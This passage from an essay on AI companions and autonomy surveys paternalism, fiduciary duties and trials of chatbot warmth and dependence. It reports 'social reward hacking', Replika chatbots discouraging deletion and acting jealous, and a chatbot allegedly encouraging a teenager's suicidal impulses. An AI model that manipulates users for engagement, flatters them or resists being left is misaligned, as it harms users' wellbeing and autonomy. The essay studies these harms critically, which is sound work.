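Yun and colleagues came close to testing whether users would endorse an influence once they saw how it worked. For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day without knowing that it had a goal for each conversation. The researchers then showed them the goals, the instructions behind them and the profiles the software had built of each person. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. The group was small, and its members had not chosen Day themselves. Still, the split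 counts against any general claim that users would accept how a companion's replies are produced, or that they would reject it.

### How a companion might strengthen autonomy

Defenders also argue that a companion can provide some of the help that relational theorists think people need to govern themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence and encouraging people to act on their own will, though it considers AI companions a more ambiguous case. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) lists possible benefits of AI companions, including the chance to explore identities outside socially accepted relationships. Someone unsure of their sexuality, for instance, could talk about it with a companion before risking a conversation with their family.

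The psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author Noorily see a similar use for people with social anxiety, autism or difficulty communicating. In *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), they write that companions offer a safe place to practise conversation and regulate emotions. They also think companions could help older people manage their medicines and keep appointments. If this works, it gives people options they didn't have before, which is the kind of freedom Raz had in mind.

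Whether an AI companion benefits someone depends largely on what company they would otherwise have. A person whom family and services have failed may realistically have no one to talk to. Quoted in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that AI companions can be better company than many real people and that we should consider what they could offer the lonely. Some studies find that users feel less lonely. A therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* makes the modest claim quoted in the title.

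Rehearsal is useful only if the real conversation happens. Frances and Noorily themselves cite early evidence that replacing people with an AI companion may make it harder to return to human company. An agreeable chatbot is also a poor substitute for an angry father or a sceptical employer, unless the user tells it to be difficult. Users can ask for something other than agreement, as Yurina Noguchi did in her instructions to Klaus, but most people never change the settings.

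### The case against paternalism

A companion may do its user little good, but that alone doesn't justify taking it away. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant" for interfering with them. He thought that people usually know their own circumstances better than others do, and that they develop their judgement by using it. The law lets adults marry unwisely or spend their evenings following a losing football club, even if their friends disapprove. A government that removed Daniel to restore Brandie's autonomy would be overriding a choice she had made, and had taken some trouble to make again when GPT-4o closed.

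Mill did allow a bystander to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986), where he separated "soft" paternalism, which prevents choices that are not voluntary enough, from "hard" paternalism, which overrides choices that are. Applied to AI companions, soft paternalism would support telling users how a company has tuned the replies, but not taking the companion away from someone who knows this and wants to keep it.

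Mill's argument protects users' choices, so it gives companies little defense against restrictions. A ban on secretly paid recommendations doesn't override any user's decision, because users never chose to receive them. China's July 2026 rules, which TechRadar reports forbid AI tools from inducing emotional dependence, are harder to classify, because restricting companies may also take away something adults want.

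### Whether lonely people have merely adapted

The case so far relies on what users say they want, and people sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster called this "adaptive preference formation" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), titled after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox doesn't notice the change in what he wants, and Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described Vasanti, an Indian woman who had long regarded her husband's violence as part of a woman's lot. Her acceptance was not evidence that the marriage was good for her. A critic can likewise argue that a lonely person's contentment with a chatbot is not evidence that the chatbot is good for them.

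But the objection would discredit many ordinary choices. People come to love the town they can afford to live in, or stop wanting a career for which they have no talent. Donald Bruckner argued in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that such adjustments can be rational. Elizabeth Barnes warned in "Disability and Adaptive Preference", published the same year, that the idea makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say they are content with their lives.

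Elster's fox, which changes its mind about the grapes, at least suggests looking for a change in what the user wants. Someone who says "I'd rather have friends, but I haven't any, so I talk to this" still wants friends and is making the best of a bad situation. The objection has more force against a user who once wanted friends and, after a year with a companion, finds people not worth the trouble. It has little force against Mina's user, who already has friends.

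Even where users' preferences have adapted to their circumstances, removing the companion may be the wrong remedy. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people in bad circumstances often choose thoughtfully among the options they have, and that outsiders should work with them to improve those options. For a lonely person, this would mean making human company easier to find. Critics could accept this argument and still object to a companion that helped cause the person's isolation.

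### Children and people in crisis

Mill restricted his principle to adults with mature faculties, so defenders can accept much stronger protection for children. Frances and Noorily report that Character.AI, an AI companion company, restricted use by under-18s soon after the mother of a 14-year-old sued over his death, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged his suicidal impulses. The company capped teenagers' use at two hours a day, banned open-ended chats and began phasing out their access. Young users filled forums with grief at losing "the only 'person' who listens". Their distress shows that the restrictions had a downside, though children who had become dependent would also be expected to react this way.

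*Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (2022) argues that robots can't be virtue friends to children but can let them exercise ethical and intellectual virtues. However, the choice to use one can't rest on the child's consent alone.

Adults in crisis are a harder problem for defenders of this view. A person's ability to judge a companion's advice can change within a week, and a company can't check for that the way it might check age. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the concern that people with existing mental health problems may use AI more than others, and that it may be more likely to worsen their symptoms. If so, people who don't fit the model of an informed adult could account for a large share of the most intensive use. Soft paternalism would allow a companion to interrupt a conversation about suicide and direct the user to human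 help, even if the user had earlier asked it never to do so.

### Voice clones with and without consent

Some of these arguments also apply to a voice clone made with the speaker's consent. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a US congresswoman whose illness had damaged her speech, addressed the House of Representatives using a clone of her earlier voice. She chose to use the clone, and it helped her take part in public life, so the arguments from paternalism and relational autonomy both apply. The argument from fiction covers an actor who licenses a voice for an audiobook, but the actor's consent isn't enough, because listeners must also know what they are hearing. Danaher's argument has little bearing on either example, because neither Wexton nor the actor is offering the clone as a friend.

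None of these arguments defends a voice clone used to impersonate someone. The listener isn't playing make-believe and gains no support from the call. Danaher's point about performances concerns feelings that nobody can inspect, whereas the fraudster lies about a plain fact, who is speaking. Cutting off a call like Deborah Del Mastro's wouldn't be paternalistic either. She was in the position of Mill's man at the bridge, because she wanted to save her daughter, and her daughter was safe.

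## The view that design and ownership decide the outcome

Voice cloning gave Jennifer Wexton back her voice, but it also lets fraudsters imitate other people's. Proponents of a third view think AI companions can likewise be used well or badly. In their view, whether closeness to a machine is free depends on what its makers designed it to achieve and who can change it.

Two companies could offer companions that are equally warm, with users who are equally fond of them. One company trains its companion to prolong conversations and can rewrite its character overnight. The other trains its companion to help with whatever the user has said she wants, and can't alter it without her agreement. Someone who objects to all simulated care would object to both companions, and someone who thinks consent is enough would accept both. On the third view, only the first company's companion threatens autonomy.

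### Standards from human relationships

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) derive standards for AI assistants from four values they find in good human relationships. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which builds such assistants. Their standards are only a minimum, so that users can decide what else they want from a chatbot.

The first value is benefit. If the burdens of a relationship consistently outweigh what a person gets from it, there is a presumption against it. Flourishing concerns whether, over the longer run, the relationship leaves people room to become who they want to be. An assistant that always agrees may please its user every day and still fail to support their flourishing.

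Manzini and colleagues assess autonomy using the test of consent from medical ethics, which requires a person to be capable of deciding, free from others' control and adequately informed. They doubt that accepting terms and conditions at the start is enough, since users can't foresee what role an assistant will come to play in their lives. Rae went to ChatGPT for advice on diet and skincare, and could hardly have agreed in advance to falling in love with it. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never design for emotional dependence, and that they test for it even when they didn't intend it.

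Care means a commitment to meeting another person's needs. Manzini and colleagues assume that software can't feel concern for anyone, so this commitment has to come from the developer. They give the example of a visually impaired person who turns down a support programme because an assistant already helps them find their way around a city. If the company then withdraws the assistant, the person has neither. Developers should therefore limit the harm to users when closing a service.

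A human friend who manipulates people risks making them angry and losing their respect. Manzini and colleagues point out that an assistant is immune to these sanctions, which is one reason they focus on the developer. But their standards are rather general. For example, OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o some weeks ahead, and we can't tell from the value of care whether that was enough notice for Brandie.

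### Approval now, at the cost of next year

Even a company that accepts these standards may find them hard to build into software, for reasons Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. "Alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Engineers usually treat those goals as fixed and use people's feedback to judge how well the system serves them. But over a long relationship, a companion can change both what its user wants and how the user judges its replies. Socioaffective alignment means making a system serve human goals while taking into account how the system and its user influence each other.

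They describe a failure called "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to clean up more mess. In the social version, a system uses emotional and relational cues to shape what people want or perceive. This leads to longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings, but harms the user's long-term wellbeing.

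Suppose a man moves to a new town and tells his AI companion in January that he wants friends there by Christmas. He joins a choir that meets on Thursdays, but every week he comes home tired and asks the companion whether he should go. It could remind him of what he said in January, or it could tell him that he has earned a quiet evening and ask about his day. He is likely to give the kinder reply a thumbs-up, and training on his ratings will make such replies more common. After a year of replies he liked, he has no friends in the town. He may also have decided, like Elster's fox, that he never cared much for choirs, in which case a satisfaction survey in December would not detect the problem.

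Nobody in this example wants to isolate him. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can recognise and guard against a direct threat. They also count emotional tactics that keep users from leaving as social reward hacking, and cite reports that Replika chatbots tried to dissuade people from deleting the app.

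The argument is mostly theoretical. Flattery is well documented, but Kirk and colleagues say that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how AI changes people's preferences over time. Wellbeing is also not the same as autonomy. If the man had told his companion that he wanted quiet evenings and no choir, the same replies would have served his own aim, even if his friends back home disapproved.

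### A map from causes to harms

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, try to trace particular harms to decisions that somebody could change. Their diagram links causes, such as commercial incentives or rushed design, to lasting traits of a companion, and links those traits to harms. One harm is reduced autonomy, by which they mean less capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. They analyse four traits in detail and mention fourteen others, including flattery.

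| Trait | Some suggested causes | Suggested effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| No natural end to the relationship | Software doesn't age, and companies want to keep customers | The user can't let go of a felt duty to the companion |
| Vulnerability to the product's closure | Poor revenue, costly upkeep and no plan for users | None listed, though the other harms include grief and expense |
| High attachment anxiety (neediness and jealousy) | Training for engagement, and jealous characters in the training text | The user sees less of other people to avoid upsetting the companion |
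| A tendency to arouse protectiveness | Designers make fear and suffering believable | The user makes major decisions out of a felt obligation to protect the companion |

Attachment anxiety shows how the map works. A company measures success by the time people spend with its companion, so training favours replies that delay a goodbye. The model has learned from many stories and posts about jealous lovers, and can easily imitate them. The companion then starts to sound hurt when its user mentions a date or a weekend away. One Replika user reported that the companion had said several times that he preferred the user not to date anyone else. A user who goes out less to avoid these scenes is giving up evenings for feelings that, on reflection, they may not believe the companion has. They also have fewer friends to turn to if they want to leave the companion.

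None of these steps is inevitable. A user may laugh at a chatbot that acts jealous and go out anyway, and a company can train the chatbot to respond differently. Knox and colleagues suggest a reply such as "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back."

Another cause on the map is design that serves only a person's immediate desires. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. The smoker resembles Frankfurt's addict who hates his craving, and the example shows how a company can give users exactly what they ask for and still weaken their control over their lives.

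Oddly, the map doesn't link a product's closure to autonomy. A company's power to end the relationship is a form of the domination that worries relational theorists, even before the company uses it. OpenAI had that power over Daniel for as long as he ran on GPT-4o.

Knox and colleagues present all the links as hypotheses for others to test. They looked for traits in real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and included those they found plausibly harmful. They also define a companion as harmful if its user is worse off than with no companion, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. A companion that has made someone's life better can therefore still count as harmful. This definition is useful to a designer looking for improvements, but it doesn't settle whether a user should give up the companion they have.

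### A duty of loyalty

Several legal scholars want to hold companies responsible for such choices by imposing a duty of loyalty like the one a doctor or lawyer owes. Balkin (2015) developed the idea of an "information fiduciary". A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first within a relationship of trust. Patients and clients can't easily check a professional's work, and the professional encourages them to rely on it, so the law forbids abusing that reliance. Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position because they keep their operations secret while inviting users to trust them. His argument concerned personal information, and he thought the companies' duties might be narrower than a doctor's.

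Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, extend the duty to the design of digital products. Loyalty can mean following a person's wishes, as a lawyer must ultimately do even when the client is making a mistake, or serving the person's best interests, as a trustee for a teenage orphan may do by refusing to buy a sports car and paying for an education instead. They prefer the trustee's kind of loyalty for online companies, because users know much less than the companies and have much less power. The duty would forbid a company to design products in ways that conflict with its users' best interests, and users couldn't sign this protection away.

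They would impose the duty on a company when it invites people's trust, controls what they experience online and holds their data, and when those people expose their vulnerabilities to it. Companies that offer AI companions seem to meet all these conditions, arguably more clearly than search engine companies do. The duty would probably rule out the "intimate" voice messages that users had to pay to hear, but not an ordinary subscription fee.

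Richards and Hartzog limit the duty to the scope of the relationship. A dating app would have to look after its users' interests in dating, but not make them brush their teeth. This limit may not narrow the duty much for AI companions, since people talk to them about almost everything.

Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, notes that the original proposal for information fiduciaries shaped academic debate but never took hold in law. He thinks there is a better case for applying it to AI systems that cultivate a user's trust. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* makes a related proposal for AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, but asks that companies have no *undisclosed* conflicts of interest. An agent that disclosed its sponsor might meet that standard and still breach the duty Richards and Hartzog propose.

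### Whether good design can survive commercial pressure

Critics of AI companions can accept everything in the causal map and still expect companies to ignore it. Manzini and colleagues themselves think existing incentives favour assistants that serve people's short-term wants. If Muldoon and Parke are right that users may stop paying once they have enough human companionship, a business loyal to its customers would have to help them leave.

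Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that a legal duty would solve this. They argued that the duty would leave the largest companies' power and surveillance-based business models in place, and might make people complacent about stronger regulation. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* also quotes their objection that the duty could help only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders". This objection seems weaker, because companies already have to obey safety and consumer laws that cost their shareholders money.

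Doctors also lose income when patients recover, and most still try to cure them. But the medical profession relies on licensing, lawsuits and professional discipline as well as good intentions. A court could probably recognise a companion that pleads with users not to leave, but it would have much more trouble establishing that a company had adjusted a companion's general warmth to keep people subscribed.

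This is why the third view covers ownership as well as design. Knox and colleagues suggest that a company's legal form and its measures of success could affect what it builds. They also want companies to publish a closure plan at launch, which might include releasing the code or handing the service to a steward. If Brandie had been able to run Daniel on her own computer, no company could have retired him. But he might have kept flattering her, and no company could have corrected that. Giving users control protects them from a company's later decisions, but it doesn't remove behaviour the model has already learned in training.

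### Who decides what is good for the user

Defenders of free choice have the opposite worry, that a company required to serve its users' best interests must first decide what those interests are. Mill would not have trusted a company to do that. Richards and Hartzog concede that every duty of loyalty contains some paternalism, and they write that loyalty is not primarily about autonomy, but "about vulnerability". This is awkward for anyone who supports the duty as a way to protect autonomy.

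Some users deliberately choose traits that a designer would remove. Knox and colleagues mention a Character.AI chatbot called "possessive boyfriend" and recognise that in choices like this, a user's wishes conflict with the designer's idea of wellbeing. An adult who enjoys the character as fiction doesn't obviously need protection from it.

One answer is to let users set the aims. Manzini and colleagues want assistants to support personal growth only for people who wish it, and Kirk and colleagues add a similar condition. Yurina Noguchi set the aims for Klaus. But users' wishes can change, as when the man in the choir example wanted friends in January and a quiet night on Thursday. His January plan was more considered, but he is entitled to change his mind, and a companion that held him to it indefinitely would serve his autonomy poorly. The companion could ask him every few months what he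 wants, though by then it may have influenced his answer.

Prohibitions avoid much of this difficulty. Richards and Hartzog distinguish rules against disloyal conduct from positive duties to act for someone's benefit. Forbidding a companion to plead with a departing user requires no theory of the good life, but requiring it to send him to choir practice does. The design view is therefore more convincing about what companies shouldn't build than about how a companion should improve its user. Even so, in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), the technology policy think tank ITIF treats a duty of loyalty proposed in North Carolina as too sweeping and prefers measures such as clear disclosure.

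### Where the three views part

Some of these disagreements are about values, and no experiment will settle them. Others depend on facts:

1. **Do companions create a dependence that users would reject on reflection?** Critics expect this to be common, and defenders expect it to be rare among informed adults. If design decides the outcome, the rate should differ markedly between products.
2. **Do companies use attachment to keep people and charge them more?** Critics think the incentives make this likely. Defenders can reply that dissatisfied customers will leave.
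3. **Does closeness make a chatbot more persuasive?** The critics' case needs attachment to weaken scrutiny. It would suffer if people were persuaded just as easily by a chatbot they had never met.
4. **How far does a familiar voice override a listener's judgement?** All three views condemn fraud, but they need to know whether a warned listener can resist it.
5. **Do these systems influence people in ways that earlier media could not?** If they don't, the comparison with novels and television becomes much stronger.
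6. **Can better rules and designs protect users without removing what they value?** The third view depends on this, and on companies keeping the better designs when they cost money.

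## Do companions create a dependence that users would not endorse?

It is hard to measure whether people would endorse an attachment on reflection. Researchers have mostly measured how much people enjoy a companion, how sad they are when it stops, how lonely they feel and how often they see other people instead. These measures bear on endorsement because an attachment is harder to defend if it grows while the pleasure fades and nothing else improves. Researchers found signs of that pattern in a large British trial, but the effects were modest. Two thirds of the participants also hadn't used AI for company in the previous year, so they may not resemble people like Brandie.

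### A trial that adjusted a chatbot's warmth

To test whether a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour causes attachment, Kirk and colleagues needed chatbots that differed in warmth and as little else as possible. They used a "steering vector" to alter Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings are open to researchers.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce a reply. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the model's own at one of the layers. Kirk and colleagues built theirs from thousands of pairs of replies, where one reply invited a bond and the other was distant. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the inviting replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

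The researchers could then multiply the vector *v* by any number λ before adding it to the model's own numbers *h*, so that the model continued from *h* + λ*v*. At λ = 1 the chatbot was very warm, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. They also used 0.5 and −0.5.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can undo it. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A weakness of the vector is that it also increased flattery. The model's flattery score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial, so people with a warm chatbot probably had a more flattering one too.

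Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A random half discussed emotional and personal subjects, and the other half debated British policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen slightly for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. Overall, participants didn't find the warm versions any more helpful.

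Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress, and over the month it was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose in every condition, but faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People with warm versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points, but the single session had no such effect.

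At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% chose to do it. This is better evidence of attachment than a rating, because it required people to do something. But participants with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye quite often, and the average difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant, so some people may have said goodbye out of politeness.

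Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social connection before and after the month. The warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04), and the margins of error rule out all but small effects. They slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Participants who discussed emotional subjects ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy.

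Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where people may have found the chatbot excessive. The median model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unaltered model to the peak. People's ratings peak at about the same warmth as their attachment, so a company that trains on ratings has a reason to stop near the point where attachment is strongest, rather than overshoot and put users off.

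### Wanting without liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to get more). The two usually go together, but a gambler may still feel drawn to a slot machine that stopped being fun years ago. Kirk and colleagues interpret their results in these terms, using ratings of engagement and likeability to measure liking and separation distress to measure wanting.

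This distinction matters for the endorsement test because people usually justify a desire by the good it brings them. A user might say she talks to her companion every night because she enjoys it or because it helps her cope. If she enjoys it less each week and isn't coping any better, she has fewer reasons to endorse her desire and begins to resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

She might still have other reasons. Separation distress is a debatable measure of craving, since people are also sad at the end of a good holiday. In long marriages the early excitement fades while attachment deepens, and hardly anyone considers that an addiction. Kirk and colleagues reply that a healthy relationship brings other benefits as it matures. In their trial, by contrast, participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week across all conditions, and somewhat faster with the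 warm versions. That is a reasonable answer, although people still felt about 10 points better understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones.

Frankfurt's test also depends on what a person thinks of their own desire, which the ratings don't measure. After the researchers explained the trial's purpose, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed taking part. But they were paid, and someone can enjoy a month of conversations without approving of the attachment it produced.

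A month with a chatbot may also change the beliefs that a person would use to judge it. Participants with warm versions moved 14 points from seeing the chatbot as a tool towards seeing it as a friend. They also became 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, although most still didn't believe this of them. This is a small, measured example of the problem Dworkin and Christman raised, that an influence may itself cause a person to endorse it.

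### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide people who respond very differently, so Kirk and colleagues also drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress, and sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

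They treat the 23.0% whose distress rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. They express warmth's contribution as a "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology for how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk.

Warm versions led to the pattern in one more person out of every 23 than cold versions did, an increase of about 4.3 percentage points. The difference was one person in 11, or about 9.1 percentage points, between people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot and people who debated policy with a cold one. Emotional conversation with a warm chatbot is closer to what companion users do, but this comparison changes the subject of conversation as well as the warmth.

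The pattern was also common among people with a cold chatbot. The first comparison's odds ratio of 1.28 and gap of 4.3 points imply that roughly 21% of them showed it, against 25% of people with a warm chatbot. Most of those who showed it with a warm chatbot would therefore presumably have done so with a cold one too, perhaps because a daily routine was ending.

"Dependence" here means a pattern in ratings, not a diagnosis. The classification counts only whether each rating trended up or down, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly is grouped with someone who was distraught. The distress trend is based on four weekly ratings, the last taken when the chatbot was about to disappear. The classification doesn't show whether anyone lost sleep, neglected a friend or tried to stop and failed. The trial gives good evidence that warmth leads some people to want a chatbot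 more while liking it less, but much weaker evidence about how many people depend on one in the ordinary sense.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. They left out transcripts that consisted only of storytelling, because a character's despair may not be the user's. At least one behaviour associated with overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot's judgement, appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but these behaviours occurred in only about a tenth of the users' messages. Visible signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of transcripts. Some harm surely goes unrecorded, but the gap between 63.2% and 10.5% suggests that a single needy message is a poor sign that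 someone is in trouble.

Habit is also a poor sign of a dependence that users would not endorse. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people for 21 days while some chatted daily with an AI companion and others played word games. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Few people would say that a daily crossword threatens autonomy, so critics need to show more than that users keep coming back.

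### People who chose to use a chatbot more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

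In the current abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

An earlier version, dated March 2025, put more emphasis on voice. In it, Fang and colleagues wrote that people with voice chatbots at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than people with text chatbots, but that this advantage disappeared with heavy use. Those comparisons adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, which the assigned condition had itself affected. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something that the treatment has changed can distort a comparison even in a randomised trial, so the more cautious current version seems safer to rely on.

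The link between heavier use and worse outcomes doesn't show that heavier use caused them. Researchers randomly assigned who got a voice, but participants chose how long to talk. Suppose a woman's partner leaves her in the second week of the trial. By the fourth week she is lonelier and talks to the chatbot every evening, but the loneliness came first. Adjusting for her initial loneliness wouldn't help, because she wasn't lonely when the trial began. Such cases are probably common. Aalto University reports that the companion users its researchers interviewed had often turned to AI during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown.

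Following people for longer helps to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over twelve months. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but the researchers found no significant effect of chatbot use on later connection. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small, and cautioned against calling them a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could be responsible.

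Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of use more directly by taking the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and used software to block access. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely. They also reported a greater sense of autonomy, by 0.18 standard deviations, though this difference had not been present at the end of the break.

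Because the people who stopped were chosen at random, this is better evidence of cause than the link in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but it doesn't show emotional dependence. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. A chatbot can apparently displace human contact even when users aren't attached to it. The results are less certain because about 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would have found it hardest to stop.

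### Relief after fifteen minutes

The evidence on short-term relief is more favourable to companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking with a friendly chatbot, talking with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell almost as much after the chatbot conversation (from 33.5 to 26.8) as after the human one (from 38.4 to 31.3). YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing felt lonelier.

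The people who talked to the chatbot also felt less lonely afterwards than they had predicted. This supports defenders of companions, because it suggests that people who have never tried one may underestimate what users get out of it. But the groups were small. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for failing a comprehension question, leaving 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one. The results held when they included those who had failed the question.

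In a longer experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and they report that it consistently reduced loneliness over a week. These people did better than a comparison group that only filled in a daily survey, which took 1.4 minutes on average, but the experiment can't establish whether another 15-minute activity would have worked as well.

Ruo-Ning Li, Folk and colleagues compared messaging a chatbot with texting another person in a study of first-semester university students. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). It fell by about 2% among those who messaged a chatbot every day, no more than among those who wrote a one-sentence daily journal.

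These results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues compared how people felt just before and just after talking, while Li's team looked for a change over two weeks. A chatbot may make someone feel better for an evening without making them less lonely the next. A fellow student, unlike a chatbot, can also become a friend. But many lonely adults don't have a campus full of newcomers looking for company, so their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be writing in a journal.

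### Companion users over a year

Most people in these experiments used a chatbot because researchers asked them to. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had chosen to use Character.AI. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", so asking people for their main purpose evidently misses many of these relationships.

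People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, especially if they used the chatbot intensively or told it a lot about themselves. In general, though, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. The difference seems to depend on what people want from a chatbot, or on the circumstances that lead them to want it.

Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they also tended to have lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship changed the link between a small social circle and low wellbeing, so there was no sign that it made up for missing friends or harmed isolated people more than others. The headline of Stanford's news item, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is stronger than a survey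 at a single point in time can support.

The team's later and longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Those whose engagement stayed high tended to have lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link.

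This fits the critics' fear that companions crowd out human company, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers used reports of chatbot use and in-person contact from the same follow-up survey, so some people may have turned to the chatbot because they had already lost touch with friends. The estimated effect on wellbeing through reduced contact was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of chatbot use. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer the follow-up survey.

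The follow-up offers some evidence on whether people can leave. By the second survey, 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI. Intensive users were more likely to have stayed, but those who had mainly wanted companionship were no more likely to have stayed than those who had come for other reasons. If companionship usually made it hard to leave, one would expect the companionship seekers to have stayed at a higher rate. Some of those who stopped may have switched to another chatbot, and the survey can't show how hard they found it to stop.

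### How relief and dependence can go together

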